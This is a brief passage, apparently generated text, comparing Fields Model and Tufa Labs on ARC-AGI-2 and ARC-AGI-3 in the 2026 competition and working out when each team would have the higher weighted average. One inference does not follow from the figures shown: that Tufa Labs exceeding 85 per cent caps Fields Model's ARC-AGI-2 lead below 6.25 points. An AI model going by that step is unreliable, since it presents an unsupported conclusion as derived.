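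In the 2026 competition, Fields Model came first on ARC-AGI-2 and second on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and first on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 72.56 per cent. Which team has the higher average therefore depends on how the two tests are weighted. Tufa Labs passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so Fields Model's lead there was less than 6.25 points. If Tufa Labs led by 10 points on ARC-AGI-3, Fields Model would have the higher average only if ARC-AGI-2 had more than about 62 per cent of the weight.
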